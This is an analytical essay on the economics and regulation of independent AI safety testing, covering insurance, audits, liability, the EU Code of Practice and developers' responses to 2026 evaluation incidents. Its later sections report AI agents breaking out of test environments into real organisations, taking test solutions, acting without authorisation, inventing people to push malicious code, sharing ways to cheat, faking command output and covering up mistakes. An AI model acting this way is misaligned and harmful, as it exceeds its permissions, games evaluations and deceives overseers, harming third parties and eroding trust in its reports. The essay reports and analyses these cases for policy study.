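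Suppose an accident would cost $500 million, and its yearly probability is 2% for a careless developer and 0.5% for a careful one. An insurer would expect to pay $10 million a year in claims for the careless developer and $2.5 million for the careful one. If inspecting each developer costs the insurer $1 million and it charges only enough to cover its costs, the annual premiums are $11 million and $3.5 million, so being careful saves a developer $7.5 million a year. Every developer that needed a policy would have this incentive, including those that no independent evaluator had tested.

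The incentive disappears if insurers can't tell the two developers apart. With no inspections and equal numbers of both kinds, each developer would pay $6.25 million. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers face this problem with companies that use AI, because they can't see which models the companies run or whether their safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to make them improve it.

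AI developers might be easier to inspect than the many businesses that use their models, especially if insurance were compulsory. But insurers can't cover unlimited losses. If the policy in the example paid at most $100 million, being careful would reduce expected claims by only $1.5 million a year. An insurer therefore has little reason to worry about catastrophic losses above that limit.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At level 4, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and recommend that the most advanced developers reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

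A level describes only how thorough an audit was, though buyers may mistake "level 1" for a safety grade. A level doesn't stop an auditor from favouring the company that pays, so Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These rules are easier to introduce than a new payment system, but they don't change who pays. America's financial auditors have had a similar overseer since 2002 and still get their fees from the companies they audit.

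### What a clean test result shows

Even an independent evaluator can miss dangerous failures. If 1,000 randomly chosen requests produce no dangerous answers, the usual statistical method gives 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar requests could produce 3,000 dangerous answers. If the evaluator tests only 20 requests and finds no dangerous answers, the failure rate could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level.

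These figures are valid only if the test requests resemble those the model will receive in use. Criminals don't choose their requests at random, and they can keep changing them until something works. The model must also behave the same way when it detects a test as it does in normal use.

Brundage and colleagues point out that a good result can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. They also warn against judging a whole company by a test of one model, since a model that passes can still cause harm if the company protects it poorly from theft or ignores warnings from its staff.

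An evaluator can therefore please a developer without lying, by running a weak test and reporting the result accurately. Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw. If a thorough test finds 90% of these flaws, about 9% of the models with a clean result still have one. If a weak test finds only 10%, the figure is about 47%, close to the 50% expected with no test. Buyers need to know how thorough the test was, because a clean result on either one would let a developer announce that independent experts had found no serious problems.

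## Harms that buyers do not bear, and rules that extend testing

Even a thorough and honest test report leads buyers to demand only the safety that they value themselves. A user who could be harmed by a chatbot's bad medical advice has a reason to choose a safer model. So does a travel agency, which may have to honour a refund policy that its chatbot invents or lose its customers' trust. But if a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients who suffer may never have dealt with the developer or its customers. Harm to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller is called external harm. Many of the dangers that evaluators test for, such as help with cyberattacks and pathogens, are mainly of this kind.

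### When informed buyers choose the less safe model

Suppose two models each sell for 10. One is more permissive and refuses fewer requests, which makes it more useful to buyers and also to criminals. An evaluator tests both models and publishes the results.

| | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to a buyer | 13 | 15 |
| Expected harm to the buyer | 1 | 2 |
| Buyer's gain after paying 10 | 2 | 3 |
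| Expected harm to strangers per buyer | 0.5 | 5 |
| Cost of supply | 6 | 4 |
| Gain to society (usefulness minus harm and cost) | 5.5 | 4 |

Before the test, buyers expected the permissive model to do them 4 units of harm and bring them only 1 unit of benefit, so they bought the cautious one. The test report shows that most of the danger is to other people. All 900 buyers read and understand the report, then switch to the permissive model, which raises the expected harm to strangers from 450 units to 4,500.

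In this example, a buyer prefers the cautious model if she cares about harm to a stranger at least 22% as much as harm to herself. A company may also avoid the permissive model because it fears a scandal. The informed share α counts only customers who would leave over a given danger, so it can be high for one danger and close to zero for another.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares what a developer would do with what would be best for society. In the model, buyers reduce the price they will pay by the harm they expect to suffer, but ignore the harm their use does to others. The developer also ignores the harm to others, except for the small part that falls on the developer.

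Suppose a licence is worth 8 to its buyer after subtracting the harm to him, and each licence sold does a little harm to all 1,000 people in the economy, including the developer. Society gains from the sale only if the harm to each person is below 0.008. The developer can charge 8 and counts only the harm to itself, so it sells whenever that harm is below 8.

The developer and society agree about models that are almost harmless, which both would release, and about models so dangerous that the developer itself would suffer badly. They disagree about all the models in between. The developer releases models that society would rather test on a small group first, and keeps selling models that society would withdraw after seeing the results. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that banning only the most dangerous models would not solve the problem.

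The gap is wider if buyers also overlook harm to themselves, because they pay more for a harmful product than they would if they knew about that harm. Test reports could correct that mistake, but would not change the harm to other people.

### Races in which everyone bears the harm

Some external harms would be so large that developers would suffer along with everyone else. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry spends more of them on speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

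Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda's explanation, in a UChicago Harris article (2026), is that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race.

For example, suppose the other companies' race has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which every company loses 100. A company that stays out expects to lose 40. If it joins, it has a one-in-four chance of winning a prize worth 100, provided there is no catastrophe. That chance is worth 15 on average (0.25 × 0.6 × 100), so the company expects to lose only 25. It therefore joins even if joining doesn't change the overall risk, though it would have preferred that nobody raced.

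In the same model, if one company can convincingly commit to going more slowly and safely, its competitors slow down too. Independent evaluators could help produce this spillover by making the commitment convincing, because competitors have little reason to believe a company's own account of how careful it is. The effect depends on competitors learning that the company has slowed down. A test showing that its AI model is very capable could instead lead them to speed up.

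In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common rules reduce the pressure to cut corners. But restricting resources such as computing power doesn't always help. When there are few companies, giving each of them more resources can lower the risk, because they spend some of them on safety.

### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability makes developers pay for external harm. Suppose that in the first example developers must pay for all harm to strangers, and competition pushes prices down to cost. The cautious model then sells for 6.5 and the permissive one for 9. Buyers gain 5.5 from the cautious model and 4 from the permissive one, so even buyers who care only about themselves choose the cautious one.

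Developers can be liable even if no evaluator has tested their models, because the claim is based on the harm and doesn't require a test result. But victims may never find out which model an attacker used. In the example, buyers go back to the permissive model if developers pay for less than two thirds of the harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that charging a developer for all the harm it causes would lead it to make the best choices for society, if the developer could pay and agreed with everyone else about the risks. Neither condition is likely to hold. Suppose a developer expects $200 million in revenue from a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, which exceeds the revenue, so releasing the model is a bad idea. But if the developer can't be made to pay more than its revenue, it expects to pay only $2 million and releases the model.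 Even with unlimited liability, it would release the model if it believed the chance of disaster was 0.1%, because it would then expect to pay $50 million.

A government could instead charge the developer $500 million before release. That would stop the release even if the developer had limited funds, but a developer that did release a model might pay heavily for harm that never happened. When a developer and the regulator disagree about the risk, the right charge also depends on what the developer believes. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate their pessimism, because pessimists would be charged less.

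Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour testing combined with approval, much as governments regulate medicines. The regulator either lets a developer release its model at once or requires a trial on a small group first. It uses the trial's results to decide whether a wider release would do more good than harm. Developers can't avoid the test by refusing an evaluator, so this approach would also cover those that now go untested.

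Developers would still tend to build models that are too risky. Suppose the best model for society would bring society a benefit of 20, while a riskier and more profitable one would bring 5. The developer wouldn't believe a regulator's threat to reject the riskier model, because once that model is built, approving it would bring society 5 and rejecting it would bring nothing.

Testing doesn't necessarily slow innovation in this model. In one numerical example, the developer chooses an innovation level of 0.6. A planner acting for society would choose only 0.16 if it had to release the AI system to everyone immediately, but 10.7 if it could test the system first and withdraw it if necessary. The scale is arbitrary, and the result depends on the test fully revealing the harm, which real evaluators can't guarantee. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that governments would have to invest heavily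 in computing power and expertise to run such a testing regime.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many people use AI through a company that has built its product on another developer's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider doesn't suffer directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

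The provider still may not invest enough. Suppose that $1 million of extra safety training would save each of ten agencies $150,000, or $1.5 million in total. If the provider can bargain for half of the savings, it would receive $750,000, which is less than the training costs, so it wouldn't do the training. The agencies would gain by paying for it together, but each negotiates its fee separately.

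In Tsoy's model, both sides can improve safety by collecting training data. The provider's data is less useful for an agency's particular task than the agency's own, so n units of it are worth only n^ρ of the agency's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. With subscription fees, and as long as the agencies also do some safety work, the provider collects

n = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)).

Here m is the number of agencies, φ is the provider's bargaining power, λ is the cost of a unit of data to an agency, and λ_p is the cost to the provider. The same formula without φ gives the best amount for the industry. With ten agencies, equal data costs, and ρ and φ both at 0.5, the provider collects 6.25 units, while the best amount for the industry is 25.

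The agencies make up the difference themselves, so in this case their chatbots are no less safe. But ten agencies each pay for work the provider could have done once. If only the provider does safety work, nobody makes up a shortfall.

Competition, by contrast, tends to make the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But fierce competition can also leave them with less profit to invest, so its overall effect on safety varies.

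Business customers in this model press for safety only because accidents cost them money. Tsoy considers everyday errors that more training data can reduce and leaves out catastrophic risks. An agency whose chatbot would never come up in a cyberattack investigation has no similar reason to pay its provider to prevent cyberattacks.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that regulating only the companies that sell the final product can make it less safe. A government might choose this approach because those companies know how customers will use the product.

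In the simplest version of their model, a model maker first brings the technology to safety level s₀, at a cost of c₀s₀². An application company then raises it to s₁, at a cost of c₁(s₁ − s₀)². The product earns r for every unit of final safety, and the two companies share the revenue. Suppose that r is 2, both cost factors are 1 and each company gets half of the revenue. (The companies bargain over the split in the full model, but a fixed split makes the effect easier to see.)

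Without regulation, each company adds 0.5, and the product reaches a safety level of 1.0. Now suppose the law requires the application company to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.9. Although the product already meets this standard, the rule lets the model maker skip safety work entirely, because the application company will have to reach 0.9 anyway.

| Rule | Model maker adds | Application company adds | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Application company's profit |
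|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Model must reach 0.6 and product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, a minimum below 0.75 changes nothing, and one between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers safety. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to requiring restaurants to inspect every ingredient while placing no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

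The last row shows why rules for both companies can work better. Without regulation, each company pays for its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. When rules require both to do more, each also benefits from the other's work, and both earn more than before.

Tsoy finds that minimum standards do not backfire in this way. A standard for the final product changes nothing if companies would have exceeded it anyway, and makes products safer if it is higher than the level they would have chosen. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their use of quadratic costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining.

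The two models also differ in how the application company responds to a less safe base model. In the example above, the application company adds 0.5 regardless of what the model maker has done. Without regulation, if the model maker does less, the product is less safe and revenue falls. The rule removes that penalty by forcing the application company to fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, companies aim for a fixed total level of safety and fill the gap even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the model maker no new reason to do less.

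Which model is more realistic may depend on the type of danger. An application company can probably train a chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it may be unable to find a hidden weakness in the AI model it has bought. Laufer stresses that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, and warns that strict rules could lead companies to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

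### What a duty to be tested adds

A law that requires independent testing and publication raises the test probability τ to 1, if the government enforces it. That isn't enough to stop a developer from skimping on safety when the harm falls on people other than its customers. The developer in the earlier examples earns 6 on each customer of an unsafe model and saves 2 per customer by skimping. If only 5% of customers would leave over harm to others, a published bad result costs it 0.3 per customer, which is less than it saves, so it keeps skimping.

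The penalty therefore matters as much as the test. The European Union's AI Act applies to developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). At a price of 10, a fine of 3% of turnover adds 0.3 per customer. That brings the total to 0.6, and skimping is still worthwhile. Losing the European market would cost 6 for every customer there, so that threat alone would be enough to deter skimping if a third of the developer's customers were in Europe. For a company like Google, which earns most of its money from other products, a fine based on total turnover would be much larger relative to what it saves on safety.

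Governments can also encourage testing through their own purchases. Suppose buyers responsible for 25% of a developer's sales already insist on a good test result, and public bodies account for another 10%. If a procurement rule makes public bodies insist on one too, the informed share rises to 35% and passes the one-third threshold from the earlier example. A public health service can refuse a model that would help someone make a pathogen, even if none of its own staff would ask for such help. Insurers can have a similar effect by refusing to cover untested models, if developers need the insurance.

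As with private buyers who refuse untested models, these conditions give a developer a reason to improve only if it can get a test.

### Outside evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models and those whose failures could spread widely. These developers must evaluate their models, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it still have to obey the Act.

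The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and good information security. Developers must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for most risks. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare its model for the evaluators' questions.

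Under one of the two exceptions, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early on, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. This avoids punishing developers for a shortage of evaluators, but the shortage may be greatest for the newest and least understood risks.

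The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on simple tests of capability, apart from negligible differences, and must not present any materially different danger. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes when the model is the developer's own.

A model released before the Code's publication can qualify as a reference model if there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable, even if no outsider has ever tested it. A developer could therefore avoid outside evaluation of a new model by comparing it with such a model. The exception is less useful at the frontier, where new models usually outperform old ones. If the old model later loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or carry out the full assessment.

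As of September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers were not on the list. The Act still requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk, but they have not accepted the Code's specific rules on outside evaluators.

The Commission began using its powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent one set of formal questions about safety, security and independent external evaluation, and another to more than 30 companies about training data and copyright. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead reports that the replies from more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, and that Chinese companies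 were among those questioned. The questions don't imply that anyone has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. For a developer that has avoided outside testing, such questions probably raise τ more than another company's test does, because they show that the regulator is willing to question developers.

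### Voluntary promises and legal thresholds

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on promises instead. Its six signatories face no legal penalty if they never bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign. In the race model, a promise of caution makes competitors more cautious only if they believe it, so the accord's effect on them depends largely on whether auditors are free to report that a company has broken its promise.

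| Arrangement | Testing involved | Developers outside it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluation and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | Those that don't offer models in the EU, and those whose models fall below the systemic-risk level |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent external evaluation, with two exceptions | Those that haven't signed, including Meta and the large Chinese developers |
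| White House accord | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Everyone except the six signatories |

Binding rules need criteria for which developers they cover. Laufer and colleagues note that the EU uses the amount of computation that went into a model, while California's SB 1047, which never became law, also used the amount of money a company had invested. Other bills use the number of parameters in a model, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

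A testing rule based on computation or spending could miss a developer that trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, since that model may gain dangerous abilities with little of either. A revenue threshold would leave out a well-funded laboratory that has nothing on sale. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be closer to the actual concern, but the government would need to give every model at least a quick test to apply it.

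Thresholds also affect developers just below them. A developer that expects crossing a threshold to bring an expensive test may stop slightly short of it or split its work between companies. That could make its model less dangerous, or it could only hide the danger from the regulator.

### Models that are hard to reach

A developer may never sell its most capable model and use it only to write code or do research, which leaves no customers who could leave and no release for a regulator to approve. Such models can still harm outsiders, as happened in July when AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face. Liability could apply here. To cover these models, a testing requirement would have to begin when a developer trains or first uses a model instead of when it sells it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that the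 EU's rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. It is less clear how far this would let the Commission examine a model that a company never intends to offer in Europe.

Open-weight models raise a different problem because a developer can't withdraw them after release. Suppose a model benefits society by 6 units a year for two years but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it does 40 units of harm a year. Either a small trial or a year on the market would show whether it is dangerous.

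| | Expected gain in year 1 | Expected gain in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now and withdraw if dangerous | 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Test for a year, then release if safe | 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Release now with no way to withdraw | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In this example, immediate release is best for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, but an open-weight model should be tested first. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can reverse an early release, so their results understate the value of testing open-weight models before release.

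EU law doesn't exempt openly licensed models with systemic risk. The Code also lists how easily users can remove a model's safeguards as a source of risk, and requires developers to test safeguards against attempts to retrain the model. An evaluator who tests only the version with safeguards would learn little about what a criminal could do after downloading the model and removing the safeguards.

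A country that requires testing can apply its rules to foreign developers who want to sell there. The EU's questions to Chinese companies are an example. But a model offered in only one country can still help someone attack a hospital in another. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore argue that governments generally need to cooperate when the use of AI in one country harms people elsewhere.

Strict treatment of domestic developers may also lead users to switch to foreign models. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Within weeks, Moonshot AI in China released a model called Kimi K3 with public weights. Laufer describes how this revived a debate about whether safeguards make a country lose its lead. This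 doesn't show that users moved from Anthropic to Moonshot, only that an alternative outside a government's control can appear quickly.

### The burden on small developers

A common objection is that mandatory testing favours large companies. A $500,000 evaluation equals 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $1 billion, but 10% for one that earns $5 million. Small developers might leave the market or never enter it, and the remaining developers could then charge more. Tsoy's warning that strict rules may drive companies out of the market supports this objection.

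One reply is to test only the models that could do great harm. The Code requires outside evaluation only for systemic-risk models, so most start-ups do not need one. Small and medium-sized developers whose models qualify can ask the AI Office for support or resources. Governments could also subsidise the tests. In Tsoy's model, subsidies raise both safety and profits, though taxpayers or the industry have to fund them.

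Another reply is that testing the underlying model once can be cheaper than testing everything built on it. If 1,000 small companies use the same model and each pays $50,000 for a full test, they spend $50 million. If the model maker instead pays $2 million to test the shared parts and each company pays $5,000 to test what it has added, the total is $7 million. This would also give duties to both the model maker and the companies that build on the model, as Laufer and colleagues recommend.

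Another reply, based on the race model, is that having fewer developers might be safer. Dziuda proposes both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. But the model concerns companies racing to build AGI, so it is a poor argument for putting costs on a small company that makes a customer-service chatbot. Having a few dominant developers would also create other dangers, and the Code lists concentration of power as an example of a risk to society.

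Exempting every small developer would be risky, because a company with 20 employees can release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Liability also deters a small company less, since it can't pay for damage beyond what it owns. For harm to people other than buyers, a model's limited abilities are therefore a stronger reason to exempt its developer than low revenue is.

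## What AI developers did after others were tested

Evidence from paper mills and workplaces can't show how AI developers behave. Better evidence would be a case in which outsiders tested one company's model and, as a result, a second company whose models nobody had tested made its model safer. AI developers made many fixes, searches and promises in 2025 and 2026, but most were not cases of this kind.

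### Fixes to the tested model

In 2025 CAISI red-teamed OpenAI's agents, and outside testers worked with the company to find and fix security flaws as they went, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May of that year, including those of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, in an ongoing programme that wasn't tied to one launch. GPT-5 came out in August, so OpenAI had a chance to fix some weaknesses before release.

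This is fairly good evidence that testing improves the model under test, although the account comes from OpenAI. It isn't evidence of a developer spillover, because OpenAI was fixing its own products. A spillover would have required a company such as Mistral to learn of a flaw in ChatGPT Agent, look for the same flaw in its own agents and remove it. Government testers may pass such knowledge between companies, but only among those that already work with them.

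### The disclosures of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that handles software downloads, used it to reach the internet, and took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI ran the test itself, so this was an accident at a developer rather than a result of independent testing. Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in the week before.

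On 23 July, within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching their records for models that had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the disclosure as the reason for the search. Six of the 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three real organisations. Anthropic was able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

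Anthropic's problem was different from OpenAI's. An outside testing firm, Irregular, ran the test environment, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its model Claude that there was no connection, so Claude generally assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. ComplexDiscovery also warns against treating the summer's incidents as one escape repeated several times.

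Irregular had invented a company for AI models to attack in a test, and the company's name happened to match a real website. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it reviewed its logs after working on the problem with one customer, and found that other customers' models had been through the same faulty test. It told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.

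Meta also heard from Irregular. Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems, after the news site The Information reported the break-in. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

Google took longer to comment publicly. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told the affected developers in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. In a statement quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google's Heather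 Adkins said the company had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with the testing firm on changes. She didn't mention a wider search of Google's records.

UK AISI discovered a separate problem through its own security monitoring. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, which the institute had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

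| Made public | Incident | Who ran the test | How the developer learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI | Its own security team noticed unusual activity |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | Anthropic, with Irregular | It searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure |
| 4 August | OpenAI's models exploited a real website | Irregular | Irregular told it |
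| Early August | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions | UK AISI | UK AISI found them and told OpenAI on 3 August |
| 5 August | Meta's model broke into a company | Irregular | Irregular told it |
| 18 September | Google's model broke into three companies | Irregular | Irregular told it in late July |

METR and Redwood Research published their review of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. They were investigating an accident, and OpenAI had never meant to release the main model involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what about 1,200 agents did over a week. The agents left each other messages on an unauthorised board, shared ways to cheat and practised faking the output of their commands. Such fakes appeared in over 7% of the transcripts. Another developer could search its own records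 for the same signs. The review didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate, so it gave competitors less help with prevention.

### What set off each search

Of the four developers, only Anthropic has publicly said that it searched its records because of a competitor's disclosure. OpenAI was already reviewing its own tests because of Hugging Face, while Meta and Google learned of their incidents from Irregular.

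Anthropic's search is good evidence that one developer's accident can lead another to examine its own records more closely. Suppose searching the records costs $200,000 and an undiscovered break-in would cost the company $5 million. The search is worth only $50,000 if the company thinks there is a 1% chance of finding a break-in, but $500,000 if a competitor's accident raises that estimate to 10%.

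Anthropic's reaction is weaker evidence about testing, because it was a response to an accident. An equally alarming evaluator's report on a competitor might have had the same effect, but most test results are less dramatic than a break-in at another company.

Irregular's role came closer to transferring findings from one model to another. The firm held records of several developers' tests, so it could check them all, and it warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. But it could do this only for its own customers, because it had no test records for other developers. Those developers could still have read Anthropic's post, which encouraged others to carry out similar reviews.

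Most of the known changes concerned how companies run tests, not the models they sell. Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). UK AISI promised tighter network controls and monitoring during each test. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic temporarily halted training and strengthened security. Anthropic said it would train its models more on the kind of behaviour Mythos 5 had shown, which could change future products. But it said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened, so customers may notice little difference.

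Irregular's precaution may give all the developers it serves safer tests that reveal less about what their models can do. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular itself argues that some tests lose their realism without it.

The most closely watched companies, which already had outside testers, later widened their searches. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by 26 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) adds that most of the results were not public and that the incidents had caused no known tangible harm. On 16 September, OpenAI had promised to investigate and report cases in which its models acted against human intentions. It had described six in recent weeks, including models that covered up mistakes and made up data.

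### Reviews and pledges that competitors copied

OpenAI announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood would assess its models' behaviour. The next day Anthropic said it was talking to METR about reviewing its own incidents, and UK AISI soon announced the same intention. The order suggests imitation, though Anthropic may have approached METR before OpenAI's announcement. With three reviews to do, METR, a small evaluator, had less time for developers that nobody had examined.

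OpenAI's response to Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, is a clearer case of copying. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days, and said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact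 confidential information, not approve the full text, and that evaluators could reveal whether it had made major redactions.

By late November both companies had done more than make promises. Anthropic had brought in Accenture and METR, and OpenAI had signed its agreements with Apollo and three other organisations. Apollo's terms on redaction are closer to the pledge than what the companies reportedly wanted in early October. But Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still took place inside the companies in mid-November.

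This shows that a leading developer will quickly match a competitor's public promise and then spend money on it, but not yet that either company's models became safer. OpenAI and Anthropic were already among the most tested developers, so the pledge mostly expanded testing where it already existed. Meta and SpaceXAI didn't promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators until the White House accord later that month, which also involved the government.

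To protect trade secrets, the companies have considered barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This could reduce the transfer of findings. Irregular was able to warn several developers because it worked for all of them. If each evaluator worked for only one developer, someone would have to pass the warning from one company to another, and confidentiality terms might forbid it.

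### Safety ratings

Published ratings cover more developers than tests do, so they could show whether the less tested ones are catching up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

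A company that matched the best developer on each criterion would score 54%, so developers have copied much less from each other than they could. For example, if three companies each scored 60% on a different third of the criteria and zero on the rest, each would score 20% overall but could reach 60% by copying the other two. The gap was widest for governance (who makes safety decisions and who checks them), where a company using all the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%.

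Some companies had weakened their commitments when they revised their policies, without clearly explaining why. Several also measured acceptable risk against what competitors were doing. Stelling and colleagues worry that this could lower standards across the industry. If a careless developer releases a dangerous model, a careful one whose policy has such a clause can argue that releasing something similar adds little risk. An untested developer could then make a tested one less safe.

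The scores measure what companies have written, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that what companies do may differ. A large developer can also reduce its legal risk by promising less, even if its engineers do the same work, because California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes a broader AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas. A company's grade could rise in a later edition because the company became safer, because it published a policy it already had, or because the graders changed their criteria. A company that improves after getting a bad grade is also responding to its own assessment, not a competitor's. Researchers could get better evidence of spillovers by comparing editions only on the criteria that stayed the same and using archived documents to score companies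 for the years before the index covered them. Improvement in those years, after competitors had received grades, would hint at spillover.

### DeepSeek and other developers that did not ask for tests

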